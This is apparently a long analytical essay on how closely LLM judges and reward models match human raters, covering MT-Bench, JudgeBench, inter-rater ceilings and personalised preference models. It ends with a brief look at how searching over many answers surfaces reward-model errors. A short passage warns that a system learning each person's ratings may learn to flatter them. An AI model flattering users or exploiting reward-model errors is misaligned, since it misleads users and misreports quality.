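MT-Bench is the usual source for the claim that LLM judges agree with humans as often as humans agree with each other. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots and about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They call these voters experts because they expected them to be more skilled than typical crowdworkers. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen judges of the given kinds agree.

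| Votes counted | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% |
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% |

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 85% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. That four-point gap is near the edge of what sampling error could produce with 859 and 479 pairs of votes, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same people and questions recur. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with raters was three points higher than the raters' agreement with each other on the first question and one point lower on the follow-up. When GPT-4 graded answers one at a time, its agreement with raters, again including ties, was 60% and 59%,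 below the human figures on both questions.

It is possible to work out from the vote counts what the disagreements on the first question were about.

| Outcome on the first question | GPT-4 and a rater | Two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 12% | 9% |
| One calls a tie, the other picks a winner | 24% | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 10% | 13% |

In most disagreements, one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie. Leaving out ties removes these disagreements, so agreement rises by almost 20 points for both GPT-4 and people.

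These results show only that, on these answers, GPT-4 agreed with a random graduate student about as often as another graduate student did. Zheng and colleagues go further when they write that GPT-4 aligns closely with the majority of humans, because they measured agreement with individuals. The results also don't show that GPT-4 predicted votes as well as possible. By the bound derived earlier, if raters agree with each other 81% of the time, a predictor could match up to 89% of their votes.

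The figures without ties also come from different sets of comparisons. GPT-4's 85% covers only comparisons where it gave the same verdict in both orders, and these are probably easier than average. Two human raters might agree on them more than 81% of the time. The figures with ties avoid most of this problem and show no clear difference between GPT-4 and a person.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may therefore help people judge better. Alternatively, many raters may have had weak preferences and been willing to accept a fluent argument for either answer, much as the participants in Wu's experiment praised answers they had rejected. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to measure how often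 an equally fluent argument for the worse answer persuades raters.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so the larger test by Norman and colleagues is a better guide to recent judges. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers, released between April 2024 and March 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. MT-Bench records expert preferences, while the JudgeBench labels mark which answer is objectively correct. The table gives results for eight of the judges.

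| Judge | Released | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | RewardBench agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 85.1% | 0.48 | 92.0% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 94.0% |
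| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 90.1% |

The paper does pair 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost exactly those values. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate between answers. But as explained earlier, the 85% leaves out human ties and kappa appears to include them. Taking the paper's own chance level of one third, a kappa of 0.484 corresponds to an agreement of

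$$p_o=\kappa(1-p_e)+p_e=0.484\times0.667+0.333\approx0.66.$$

This is the same 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Much of the apparent fall from 85% to 0.48 therefore comes from counting ties instead of leaving them out.

Norman and colleagues call a kappa of 0.48 moderate, and give no human figure to compare it with. The 2023 results supply one. Two raters agreed on 63% of first questions and 67% of follow-ups with ties included, which gives

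$$\kappa=\frac{0.63-0.333}{0.667}\approx0.45\quad\text{and}\quad\kappa=\frac{0.67-0.333}{0.667}\approx0.51.$$

Using the raters' actual share of ties instead of one third lowers both values by about 0.02. On MT-Bench, the best LLM judges of early 2026 agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, even after correcting for chance. The low kappa mostly reflects how often the experts disagreed.

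The raw agreement figures may also exclude pairs that the judges called ties. *JudgeBench* has only two possible labels, so 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93 if the labels are balanced. The paper reports 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and moderately uneven labels wouldn't lower kappa that far. Both numbers would fit if the judge called about 5% of the pairs ties and the agreement figure excluded them.

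Newer LLM judges are much better at identifying correct answers but barely better at predicting human preferences. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, agreement rose from 67% to 81% on *JudgeBench*, which tests correctness, but only from 83.2% to 83.6% on MT-Bench, which tests preferences. All 21 judges score within about six points of each other on MT-Bench, probably because they are close to the ceiling. Two human raters agree about 81 or 82% of the time when ties are excluded, which puts the ceiling at no more than about 90%. MT-Bench can therefore no longer show much progress in judging, and a good score on it is weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on *JudgeBench*.

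These results may understate what the newest models can do, because Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the extended reasoning that several of the judges normally do before answering. They did this to make the judges comparable.

### Consistent judges can still be biased

Norman and colleagues also showed 17 of the judges the same MT-Bench items three to five times, using the setting that minimises randomness. On average, the judges gave their most common verdict for an item 96.9% of the time. People in the studies described earlier repeated their choices only about 70% of the time, although those studies used different tasks.

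Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on 9.9% of MT-Bench items and 17.3% of *JudgeBench* items on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed less than 4% of their verdicts on either benchmark, while Qwen 3 8B changed 19% on MT-Bench and 37% on *JudgeBench*. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, with a score of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on MT-Bench it favoured one position in about 69% of its verdicts. High repeatability and position bias, a combination Norman and colleagues call a paradox, can occur together because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Repeating the question reduces random error but does not reduce a stable bias, such as a bias towards one position or the slight lean towards crowdworkers over experts that *Whose Gold?* reported.

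The evidence on length is less convincing. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found correlations below 0.011 for every judge, which they take as a sign that bias towards long answers has shrunk. Such low values are odd because, if MT-Bench raters prefer longer answers, as Arena voters do, a judge that usually agrees with them should show some correlation even without any bias of its own. A correlation also can't separate a preference for length from a preference for the better content that long answers may contain.

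An older test by Zheng and colleagues separated length from content by taking 23 answers that contained a list and padding each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 21 times, and GPT-4 did so twice. Repeating this test on current judges would give better evidence of whether they favor longer answers than the correlation does.

### Agreement on different kinds of task

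LLM judges agree well with human raters when they have a correct answer to compare against. In *Judge's Verdict*, 54 models graded 1,994 answers to factual questions against a reference answer, and three trained annotators graded each answer as wrong, partly right or right. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. Five models had a higher kappa with the annotators, led by Mixtral 8x22B at 0.813.

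The paper's main result is more favorable to the models, with 27 reaching the top tier under a test that allows for variation among the human pairs. The lowest kappa among the 27 is 0.753. The paper labels four of the best models "super-consistent" and raises two possible explanations, that they are more reliable than people or that they miss real nuance. The result could arise without either, because a predictor that picks the pool's most common verdict agrees with individuals more often than they agree with each other, as the ceiling calculations showed. Newer models don't always rank higher. For example, Llama 3 70B scored 0.811 and the much newer GPT-5 chat model scored 0.720.

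Results vary more when the judge has no reference answer. Of the judges described earlier, those in the TASTE study did worse than a single designer, while the one in *STATe-of-Thoughts* usually did at least as well as a person at picking the more persuasive argument.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared several kinds of task with the same raters. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

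$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\text{variance between items}}{\text{variance between items}+\text{variance between raters}+\text{remaining variance}}.$$

This measure of agreement is 1 when raters give identical scores, and unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is stricter than another. For a panel's average score, the last two terms shrink as the panel grows. The human column in the table is therefore also an estimate of how well the average score of 12 students would agree with that of another 12 similar students.

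| Benchmark, scored from 0 to 5 | What raters score | Average of 12 people | People's average against the models' average | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.98 | 0.91 | 10% |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.95 | 0.89 | 10% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.95 | 0.86 | 13% |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.93 | 0.58 | 10% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.88 | 0.57 | 16% |
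| MT-Bench | Open-ended answers | 0.90 | 0.52 | 9% |

The models came fairly close to people on similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but fell well short on summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers. Part of the reason the MT-Bench result seems to contradict the earlier finding, that judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other, is that it compares the models with the average of 12 people instead of with one person. The panel's 0.90 implies that two individual students would reach only about 0.43 with each other, so the models would look respectable next to a single person. Averaging 12 people removes much of the individual noise, which reveals that the models' scores differ from the shared human view. Six more students should reach about 0.86 with the original 12, while the six models reached 0.52.

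The 0.52 is based on only 25 items, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.75. Scoring one answer is also a different task from choosing between two. The average gap was smallest on MT-Bench, at 9% of the scale, so the models' scores were close to people's in absolute terms. The models mostly erred in judging which answers deserved slightly more or less than the rest.

Pooling all six benchmarks raises agreement to 0.853, because sentence pairs and toxic statements differ far more from each other than two chatbot answers do. Li and colleagues warn that such pooled figures hide the weak results. Their main recommendation, a 0–5 scale, has less support. Agreement was 0.853 on that scale, 0.840 on a 0–100 scale and 0.805 on a 0–10 scale, and 150 items are too few to tell whether the difference between the top two is real. On MT-Bench, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale.

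### High correlation with the wrong scores

Researchers sometimes validate judges by correlation alone, but a judge can score every item too low and still correlate perfectly with people. Correlation also misses errors in the spread of scores. If people give three actions average scores of 2, 4 and 6, a judge that scores them 1, 4 and 7 has a correlation of 1 even though two of its scores are wrong.

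The practical difference between correlation and absolute agreement varies. The overly strict judge described earlier from *Judge's Verdict* was hypothetical. Among the 36 real judges with a correlation of at least 0.80, the lowest kappa was 0.709, so the two measures gave similar results on that task. GPT-4o, a typical borderline case, had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728. On SummEval, however, Li and colleagues found a fairly high correlation but much lower absolute agreement.

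A model's moral ratings can correlate strongly with people's and still differ from them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues later compared two models' predictions with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

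Both models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and text-davinci-003 is even older. The comparison is also harsher than it looks, because an average over 940 people is less extreme than many of the individual ratings. If 80% of people give an action the worst possible score and the rest call it neutral, the average is noticeably above the worst score, even though most people chose it. A model that answered like a typical person would therefore look too extreme. It would still predict the average badly, which matters to anyone who wants to replace a survey with a model.

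The models also used few distinct scores. One used nine across the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Averages over hundreds of people almost always differ in some decimal place, so a single person would probably have repeated scores too. But Ohio State University reports that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different. Such ties are a bigger problem for predicting preferences than extreme scores, which can leave the ranking unchanged. A model that uses nine scores for 60 situations must give the same score to both situations in at least 171 of the 1,770 possible pairs.

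## Predicting one person's ratings instead of the pool's

Every predictor described so far gives the same answer whoever the rater is. On the necklace question, such a pooled predictor picks the long answer, so it is wrong about the two raters who preferred the short one. If those two dislike long lists in general, it will keep mispredicting their choices. An individual predictor is given information about the rater, such as their past votes, and could learn to predict a different choice for them.

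### What knowing the rater can add

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B. A pooled predictor picks A for everyone, so it matches 60% of the votes and is wrong about every rater in the minority. A predictor given each rater's group could match every vote.

The same 60–40 split can arise even if people have no lasting differences. If every rater picks A six times out of ten, knowing who is voting doesn't help, and no predictor can exceed 60% accuracy. The table also includes a case in between, where raters have lasting preferences but don't always follow them.

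| How raters choose | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own choice | Pooled ceiling | Individual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 52% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% choose A nine times in ten, 40% choose B nine times in ten | 51% | 82% | 58% | 90% |
| Everyone chooses A six times in ten | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |

The top and bottom rows produce the same votes if each person votes once. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask the same people again, or check whether someone's votes on some comparisons predict their votes on others.

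If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ chooses A on item $i$, the individual ceiling for $M$ raters and $N$ items is

$$c_{\text{ind}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max(p_{ij},\,1-p_{ij}).$$

The accuracy ceiling for predicting one person's ratings can't be lower than the pooled ceiling, because an individual predictor can always make the same guesses as a pooled one. It is higher only when some raters usually disagree with the pool's majority choice. If the pool picks A 60% of the time and one rater picks it 95% of the time, that rater is easier to predict than the pool, but the best guess is A either way, so information about the rater doesn't improve accuracy.

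A rater's self-consistency limits how far the ceiling can rise. By the bound derived earlier, someone who repeats 82% of their choices has an individual ceiling between 82% and 90%. Real raters often repeat fewer of their choices, and lasting differences between people explained only about a quarter of the disagreement on the older language tasks described earlier. Knowing the rater is therefore likely to add much less than the 40 points in the top row.

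### Predicting the split without knowing the rater

A model that predicts the pool's ratings can show that the pool is divided, as one of the LeWiDi-2025 tasks required. But it can predict vote shares well and still be unable to predict who cast which vote.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train LLM judges to predict the share of the pool that prefers an answer. Their more successful method needs only one vote per comparison. The judge outputs a probability $p$ that answer B is better and receives a reward of $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the vote is for B and 0 if it is for A. If 60% of the pool prefers B, a judge that outputs 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.76, while one that outputs 1 receives only 0.60. The average reward is highest when $p$ matches the pool's share, even though no single comparison reveals that share. For a fixed number of votes, training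 with one vote per comparison worked better than training on fewer comparisons with ten votes each.

The researchers measured the squared gap between the judge's probability and the share of ten votes. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, the average gap fell from 0.116 to 0.076. A simpler method, rescaling the original model's probabilities with a single fitted number, achieved most of that improvement by lowering the gap to 0.084. An average squared gap of 0.076 means a typical error of about 28 percentage points, although some of that error comes from the noise in ten votes.

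Nearly all of these votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that a model can learn the splits in a simulated pool. Splits among real people may be easier or harder to learn. On PandaLM, a separate test with human labels, the trained judge agreed with people 73% of the time, more than GPT-4 did.

### Correcting for how each rater uses the scale

The simplest way to use information about a rater is to keep the pooled reward model and adjust its scores for each person. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this with PRISM, a public collection in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Some of these people score generously, and some use only part of the scale. The method gives rater $j$ a slope $\alpha_j$ and an offset $\beta_j$, which convert the shared reward $r(x)$ for an answer $x$ into a predicted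 score:

$$\text{predicted score}=\alpha_j\,r(x)+\beta_j.$$

Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

$$\omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much raters truly vary and $V_j$ is the sampling error in this rater's estimate. To see what this does, ignore the slope and suppose that raters' true offsets have a variance of 225 and single ratings have a noise variance of 529. After five ratings, $V_j$ is about 106 and the weight is 0.68. A rater who has scored 20 points above expectation so far gets a correction of 13.6 points. After one rating, the weight would be 0.30 and the correction only 6 points.

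Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants. The table gives the root mean squared error, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily.

| Correction to the shared score | Error on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| The same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate slope and offset per rater, without pulling towards the average | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.6% compared with using the same correction for everyone. Correcting only the offset reduces it by 7.5%, and that reduction remains when Raj scrambles the reward model's scores so that they carry no information about the answers. So PEBS mostly learns how generous a rater is, which is little help in predicting which answers the rater likes.

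The method also leaves accuracy on comparisons unchanged. If the shared model scores A above B, multiplying both scores by the same positive slope and adding the same offset keeps A ahead. Raj proves this and finds the same accuracy, 68.34%, with and without the personal correction. In the 60–40 example, PEBS would still predict A for everybody. It might be useful in training, where the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction.

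Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on those pairs. Accuracy on comparisons rose by about 9 points for one model and 13 for another. The people in the test were not in the training data, so the gain can't come from training on their tastes. More consistent training labels seem a likelier cause.

PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat the common correction, and with around three it does worse. Even with all the available ratings, it increased the error for 28% of participants. Demographic information is a poor substitute for the ratings. Raj tested whether the personal corrections were linked to six characteristics, including age, education and politics. Only the link between gender and the offset held up, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

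### Mixing shared tastes in personal proportions

To predict different winners for different people, a model has to let their tastes diverge. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater their own weights on them. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses the same technique and sets out how it works. With $K$ shared functions $v_1,\dots,v_K$, the reward for rater $n$ is

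$$R_n(x)=w_{n1}v_1(x)+\dots+w_{nK}v_K(x).$$

For example, one function might reward detail, scoring the long answer about necklaces 1.5 and the short one 0.3, while another rewards brevity and scores them 0.2 and 1.2. For a rater with weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity, the long answer's reward is 1.24 and the short one's is 0.48. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a 68% chance of choosing the long answer. With the weights reversed, the rewards are 0.46 and 1.02, and the chance falls to 36%.

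In practice, training finds the functions and the weights together, by making the recorded votes of all raters as probable as possible. No one specifies qualities such as detail and brevity in advance, and the learned functions need not match any quality a person could name. For a new rater, the functions stay fixed and the model estimates only the $K$ weights. Freedman cites related work in which ten comparisons were enough.

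The saving depends on new raters having tastes that the original raters also had. If no shared function captures a preference for humour, no choice of weights can express that preference. The original version of LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so when every shared function scores A above B, the model must predict that every rater prefers A. Freedman drops that restriction so that the model can represent a rater who dislikes something others like.

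*LoRe* reports more accurate predictions than the methods it was compared with, including for people who were not in the training data. This is encouraging, but beating other personalised methods is a weaker result than predicting a person's ratings almost as well as that person's own repeat ratings would. Freedman's own demonstration uses simulated raters from different centuries, so it adds no evidence about accuracy for real people.

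### Showing the model a rater's past verdicts

A developer can also skip the training and put examples of the rater's past judgments in an LLM judge's prompt. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 professional annotators on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each of the two criteria, 21 of them judged 100 comparisons, choosing A, B or neutral. The researchers set aside 40 judgments from each set of 100 as possible examples and tested the judge on the other 60.

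The judge first receives between one and eight of the rater's past judgments, usually balanced between neutral verdicts and preferences, and predicts whether this rater would have a preference on the new item. If so, it then receives examples in which the rater preferred A or B and predicts which one the rater would prefer. Some versions add a log of mouse movements and clicks. Others add the rater's spoken explanation, which the researchers recorded while the rater watched a replay of the session. There are 64 versions, one for each combination of four models, four numbers of examples and four sets of information.

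The table covers items on which at least two of the three people who judged them gave the same verdict.

| Predictor of one rater's verdict | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The majority of the three raters, this rater included | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 versions | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| This rater's commonest verdict every time | 50.2% | 46.4% |
| The pool's commonest verdict every time | 45.1% | 34.3% |

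The average version does slightly worse on harmlessness than a rule that always predicts the rater's most common verdict. It does about 6 points better on helpfulness, but in the paper's test across raters it did not beat the rule by a statistically significant margin on either criterion.

Most of the large gap to the majority is an artefact, because the rater's own vote helps decide the majority that is then used to predict it. The TASTE ceiling has the same problem. If three raters chose at random among the three verdicts, the majority would still match a given rater 71% of the time on items that had a majority.

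It is possible to estimate what the other two raters' votes alone would predict. The majority matches all three raters on a unanimous item and two of three on a split one, so 79.8% implies that about 39% of the harmlessness items were unanimous. On those, the other two votes give the right prediction. On a split item, they are wrong about the dissenter and cancel out for each of the other two raters, leaving a coin toss. That gives

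$$0.39+0.61\times\tfrac{1}{3}\approx0.60.$$

The same calculation gives about 53% for helpfulness. By this calculation, the average version of PersonaJudge scores about 11 points below two colleagues' votes on harmlessness and roughly equals them on helpfulness.

Averaging over 64 versions hides the better ones. He and colleagues recommend a version that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations. Across all test items, it reaches 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, while always guessing the rater's most common verdict would score about 50% and 47%. But they chose this version for its results on those same items, so some of its lead is probably luck. When they corrected for testing so many versions, only three beat the same model without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

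### Whether the gain comes from knowing the person

PersonaJudge's success on items where a rater disagreed with the majority doesn't prove that its predictions draw on information about that rater, although He and colleagues offer it as decisive evidence that they do. PersonaJudge gave the rater's exact verdict on 36.7% of these items for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. A predictor that copies the majority scores zero, but only because the items were selected for disagreement with the majority, and a random guess among three verdicts would be right 33% of the time. An ordinary judge given no information about the rater would also agree with some dissenters, for instance when two people say neutral and a third picks the answer that is in fact slightly better.

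A control experiment in the same paper is much more convincing evidence that the judge learns something about the person, though not very much. It compared predictions made with a rater's own examples to predictions made with other raters' examples, keeping the model and the number of examples the same. Using the rater's own examples raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness. With eight examples, the advantage was about 4 points on both.

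The judge may often be learning how readily someone chooses neutral. The annotators did so on 44% of harmlessness items and 31% of helpfulness items, while the models without examples did so on only 0.1% to 4%. For one rater, the best of the four models without examples was right on 18% of harmlessness items, and four examples raised average accuracy to 78%. A jump that large would be much easier to explain if this rater said neutral most of the time than if the judge had learned subtle tastes. Among the ten people who did both tasks, the rate of neutral verdicts on one task correlated at 0.73 with the rate on the other, but the judge's accuracy in predicting them on one task had little relation to its accuracy on the other.

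Adding explanations raised accuracy, averaged over models and numbers of examples, from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding the log of clicks lowered it on both. The log takes no extra time to collect, while a spoken explanation takes about five minutes per item, compared with under a minute for the judgment itself.

He and colleagues did not have the annotators repeat any judgments, so nobody knows how close 58% is to the ceiling for these raters. The recommended version is doing very well if they would repeat 60% of their verdicts, but misses most of what makes them predictable if they would repeat 90%.

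### Raters who judge on someone else's behalf

Some studies of personalised chatbots collect preferences from people other than the user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had language models infer lasting facts about each user. Other models then wrote a generic answer and a personalised answer to a new prompt. Three annotators said on a five-point scale which answer they preferred, given the inferred facts about the user.

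Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the human scores, and the best prompted judge reached about 0.37. The researchers conclude that such models are far from reliable judges of personalisation. But the annotators correlated at only 0.325 with one another. At that level of agreement, one annotator should correlate at about 0.40 with the average of the other two, and a perfect predictor could reach about 0.77 with the average of all three. If the reported correlations use averaged ratings, the best judge is nearly as good as one more annotator but well short of the 0.77 maximum.

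None of this measures how well a model predicts a user's own ratings, because the annotators were judging answers on behalf of strangers. Zhang, Liu and August acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge. For example, an annotator may think a programmer wants code in the answer when the programmer would rather have a plain explanation.

The study's earlier stages show another obstacle to predicting individuals. Models often drew lasting conclusions from thin evidence, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. They also marked 40 to 60% of the inferred facts as relevant to a given prompt, compared with about 20% for the annotators. A predictor that relies on such a profile could do worse than one with no information about the user. In a small test, using a small model trained on human judgments to spot unsupported facts raised the share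 of facts that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90%.

### Surveys, interviews and digital twins

Researchers have also tried to predict individuals' answers outside chatbot rating, where they can collect much more information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour. The participants took the survey themselves twice, two weeks apart.

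The model matched participants' answers about 69% of the time, and participants matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The headline figure divides one by the other:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{model's match with the person}}{\text{person's match with themselves}}\approx\frac{0.69}{0.81}\approx0.85.$$

The division is reasonable, since a model shouldn't be penalised for failing to predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But the model was still wrong about nearly a third of the answers, which is easy to miss if 85% normalised accuracy is read as 85% of answers predicted correctly.

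A predictor can also score higher than a rater's self-consistency. In the middle row of the table at the start of this section, raters repeat 82% of their choices and a perfect predictor matches 90%, so its normalised accuracy would be 110%. A normalised accuracy of 100% means only that the model predicts a person's answer as well as their own earlier answer does.

A model can also raise its normalised accuracy by predicting what most people would say. The model in Park and colleagues' study still reached about 71% when it was given only basic demographic facts instead of the interview. The interview added around 14 points, and that gain is a better measure of what the model learned about the person.

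A correlation across people removes most of that credit. If 90% of respondents say yes to a question, a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, but it can't identify who said no. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of correlation to test "digital twins", which are language models given a large record of one person's past answers. Over 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between twins and their human counterparts averaged only about 0.2. The personal records helped the twins capture relative differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answers.

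The two studies used different questions and different personal information, so their figures don't contradict each other. A model can match most of a person's answers because that person resembles other people, and still be poor at predicting where that person differs from them.

### Choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was a strong predictor of people's pooled preferences about major aspects of life. American participants read pairs of completed life stories and chose which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described work, family and friendships, with income and age at death varied at random. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population. GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories before the human results were public,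 so it is unlikely to have learned those results in training.

A person's choice was easier to predict from GPT-5.4's choice than from another person's. As explained earlier, the best pooled predictor should always do at least as well as another person's choice. The correlation between two people's choices was only 0.22, which corresponds to agreement on about 61% of pairs. By the earlier bound, a predictor with no information about the individual could match at most about 73% of that person's choices.

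Abdel Haq and colleagues recognise that GPT-5.4 may just be less noisy than a single respondent. They fit a statistical model that separates noise from real differences in preference, and estimate that GPT-5.4 identifies the majority's choice in 86 to 92% of pairs. Its valuations of longevity and hardship at work were also within 50% of those implied by the human choices. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can predict a lot about what Americans as a group want from life. But it must still be wrong about at least a quarter of individual choices, and the researchers say they cannot establish whether it can predict specific individuals' choices.

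### Whether developers should model individuals

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled votes produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the model learns to be direct and serves the other 40% poorly. The problem grows with the number of things people disagree about. If three preferences are independent and each splits 60–40, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea adds that users' satisfaction is weak evidence for the current approach, because they have never tried a model that fits them better.

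The argument for personalisation is strong where people's lasting preferences differ, as they seem to over length and format. The results above don't support Gârbacea's further claim that personalisation would help minorities without making anyone else worse off. PEBS made predictions worse for more than a quarter of the people it was meant to serve, and a wrong guess about someone's taste could easily serve them worse than a generic answer.

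The shortage of ratings is a serious practical obstacle. Gârbacea replies that a few examples per person can be enough, and cites gains of 15 to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Ten comparisons may well be enough to estimate a few weights in a model like LoRe, but a developer can learn much less from them about how someone's preferences change between a medical question and a joke. Most users also never rate anything as systematically as annotators do.

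Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to be worth modelling. Gârbacea argues that instability calls for more sophisticated models, which should separate lasting tastes from those that depend on the situation. This works if the developer can observe the situation, such as whether the user is in a hurry, but not for the part of a vote that the rater wouldn't repeat under the same conditions. The repeat studies suggest that this part is large.

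Personalisation also requires a record of what people like, and even innocuous preferences can reveal political views, health problems or sexual orientation. Companies may be tempted to collect more data than they need. In PersonaJudge, using the detailed log of clicks and mouse movements made the predictions worse, so collecting it would have reduced raters' privacy without any benefit.

The most worrying risk is that a system that learns what each person rates highly will learn to flatter them. Gârbacea proposes letting tone, length and format vary between users, but not factual accuracy or safety. This is a sensible policy but difficult to build into a predictor, because the data don't show whether a rater chose an answer for being short or for confirming their politics. A predictor of one person's ratings becomes more accurate by learning both preferences, and someone has to decide afterwards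 which of them the chatbot may act on.

Predictions of individual preferences can also be used to choose one answer for everybody. Freedman proposes using personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks one. When values change, the developer collects a few new comparisons and adds jurors without retraining the rest. Training on pooled votes already combines people's preferences, but a jury makes the rule for combining them visible. In Freedman's simulations, changing the voting rule could change the answer the same jurors chose.

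## Whether accuracy holds on new kinds of text and under optimisation

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from pairs of answers that researchers had already collected. But developers use reward models to choose the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model, or to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Both methods favour answers that score well, and the reward model's mistakes are far more common among those answers than among ordinary pairs.

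### Why a search finds the mistakes

Suppose a predictor ranks answers perfectly except for one answer in 1,000, which it rates above everything else whatever its quality. A random pair includes such an answer about 0.2% of the time, and in half of those cases the overrated answer is the better one anyway. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore 99.9%.

Now a developer generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The predictor's favourite is a mistake whenever at least one of the $N$ answers is overrated, which happens with probability

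$$1-0.999^N.$$

| Answers searched | Chance that the top-scoring answer is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
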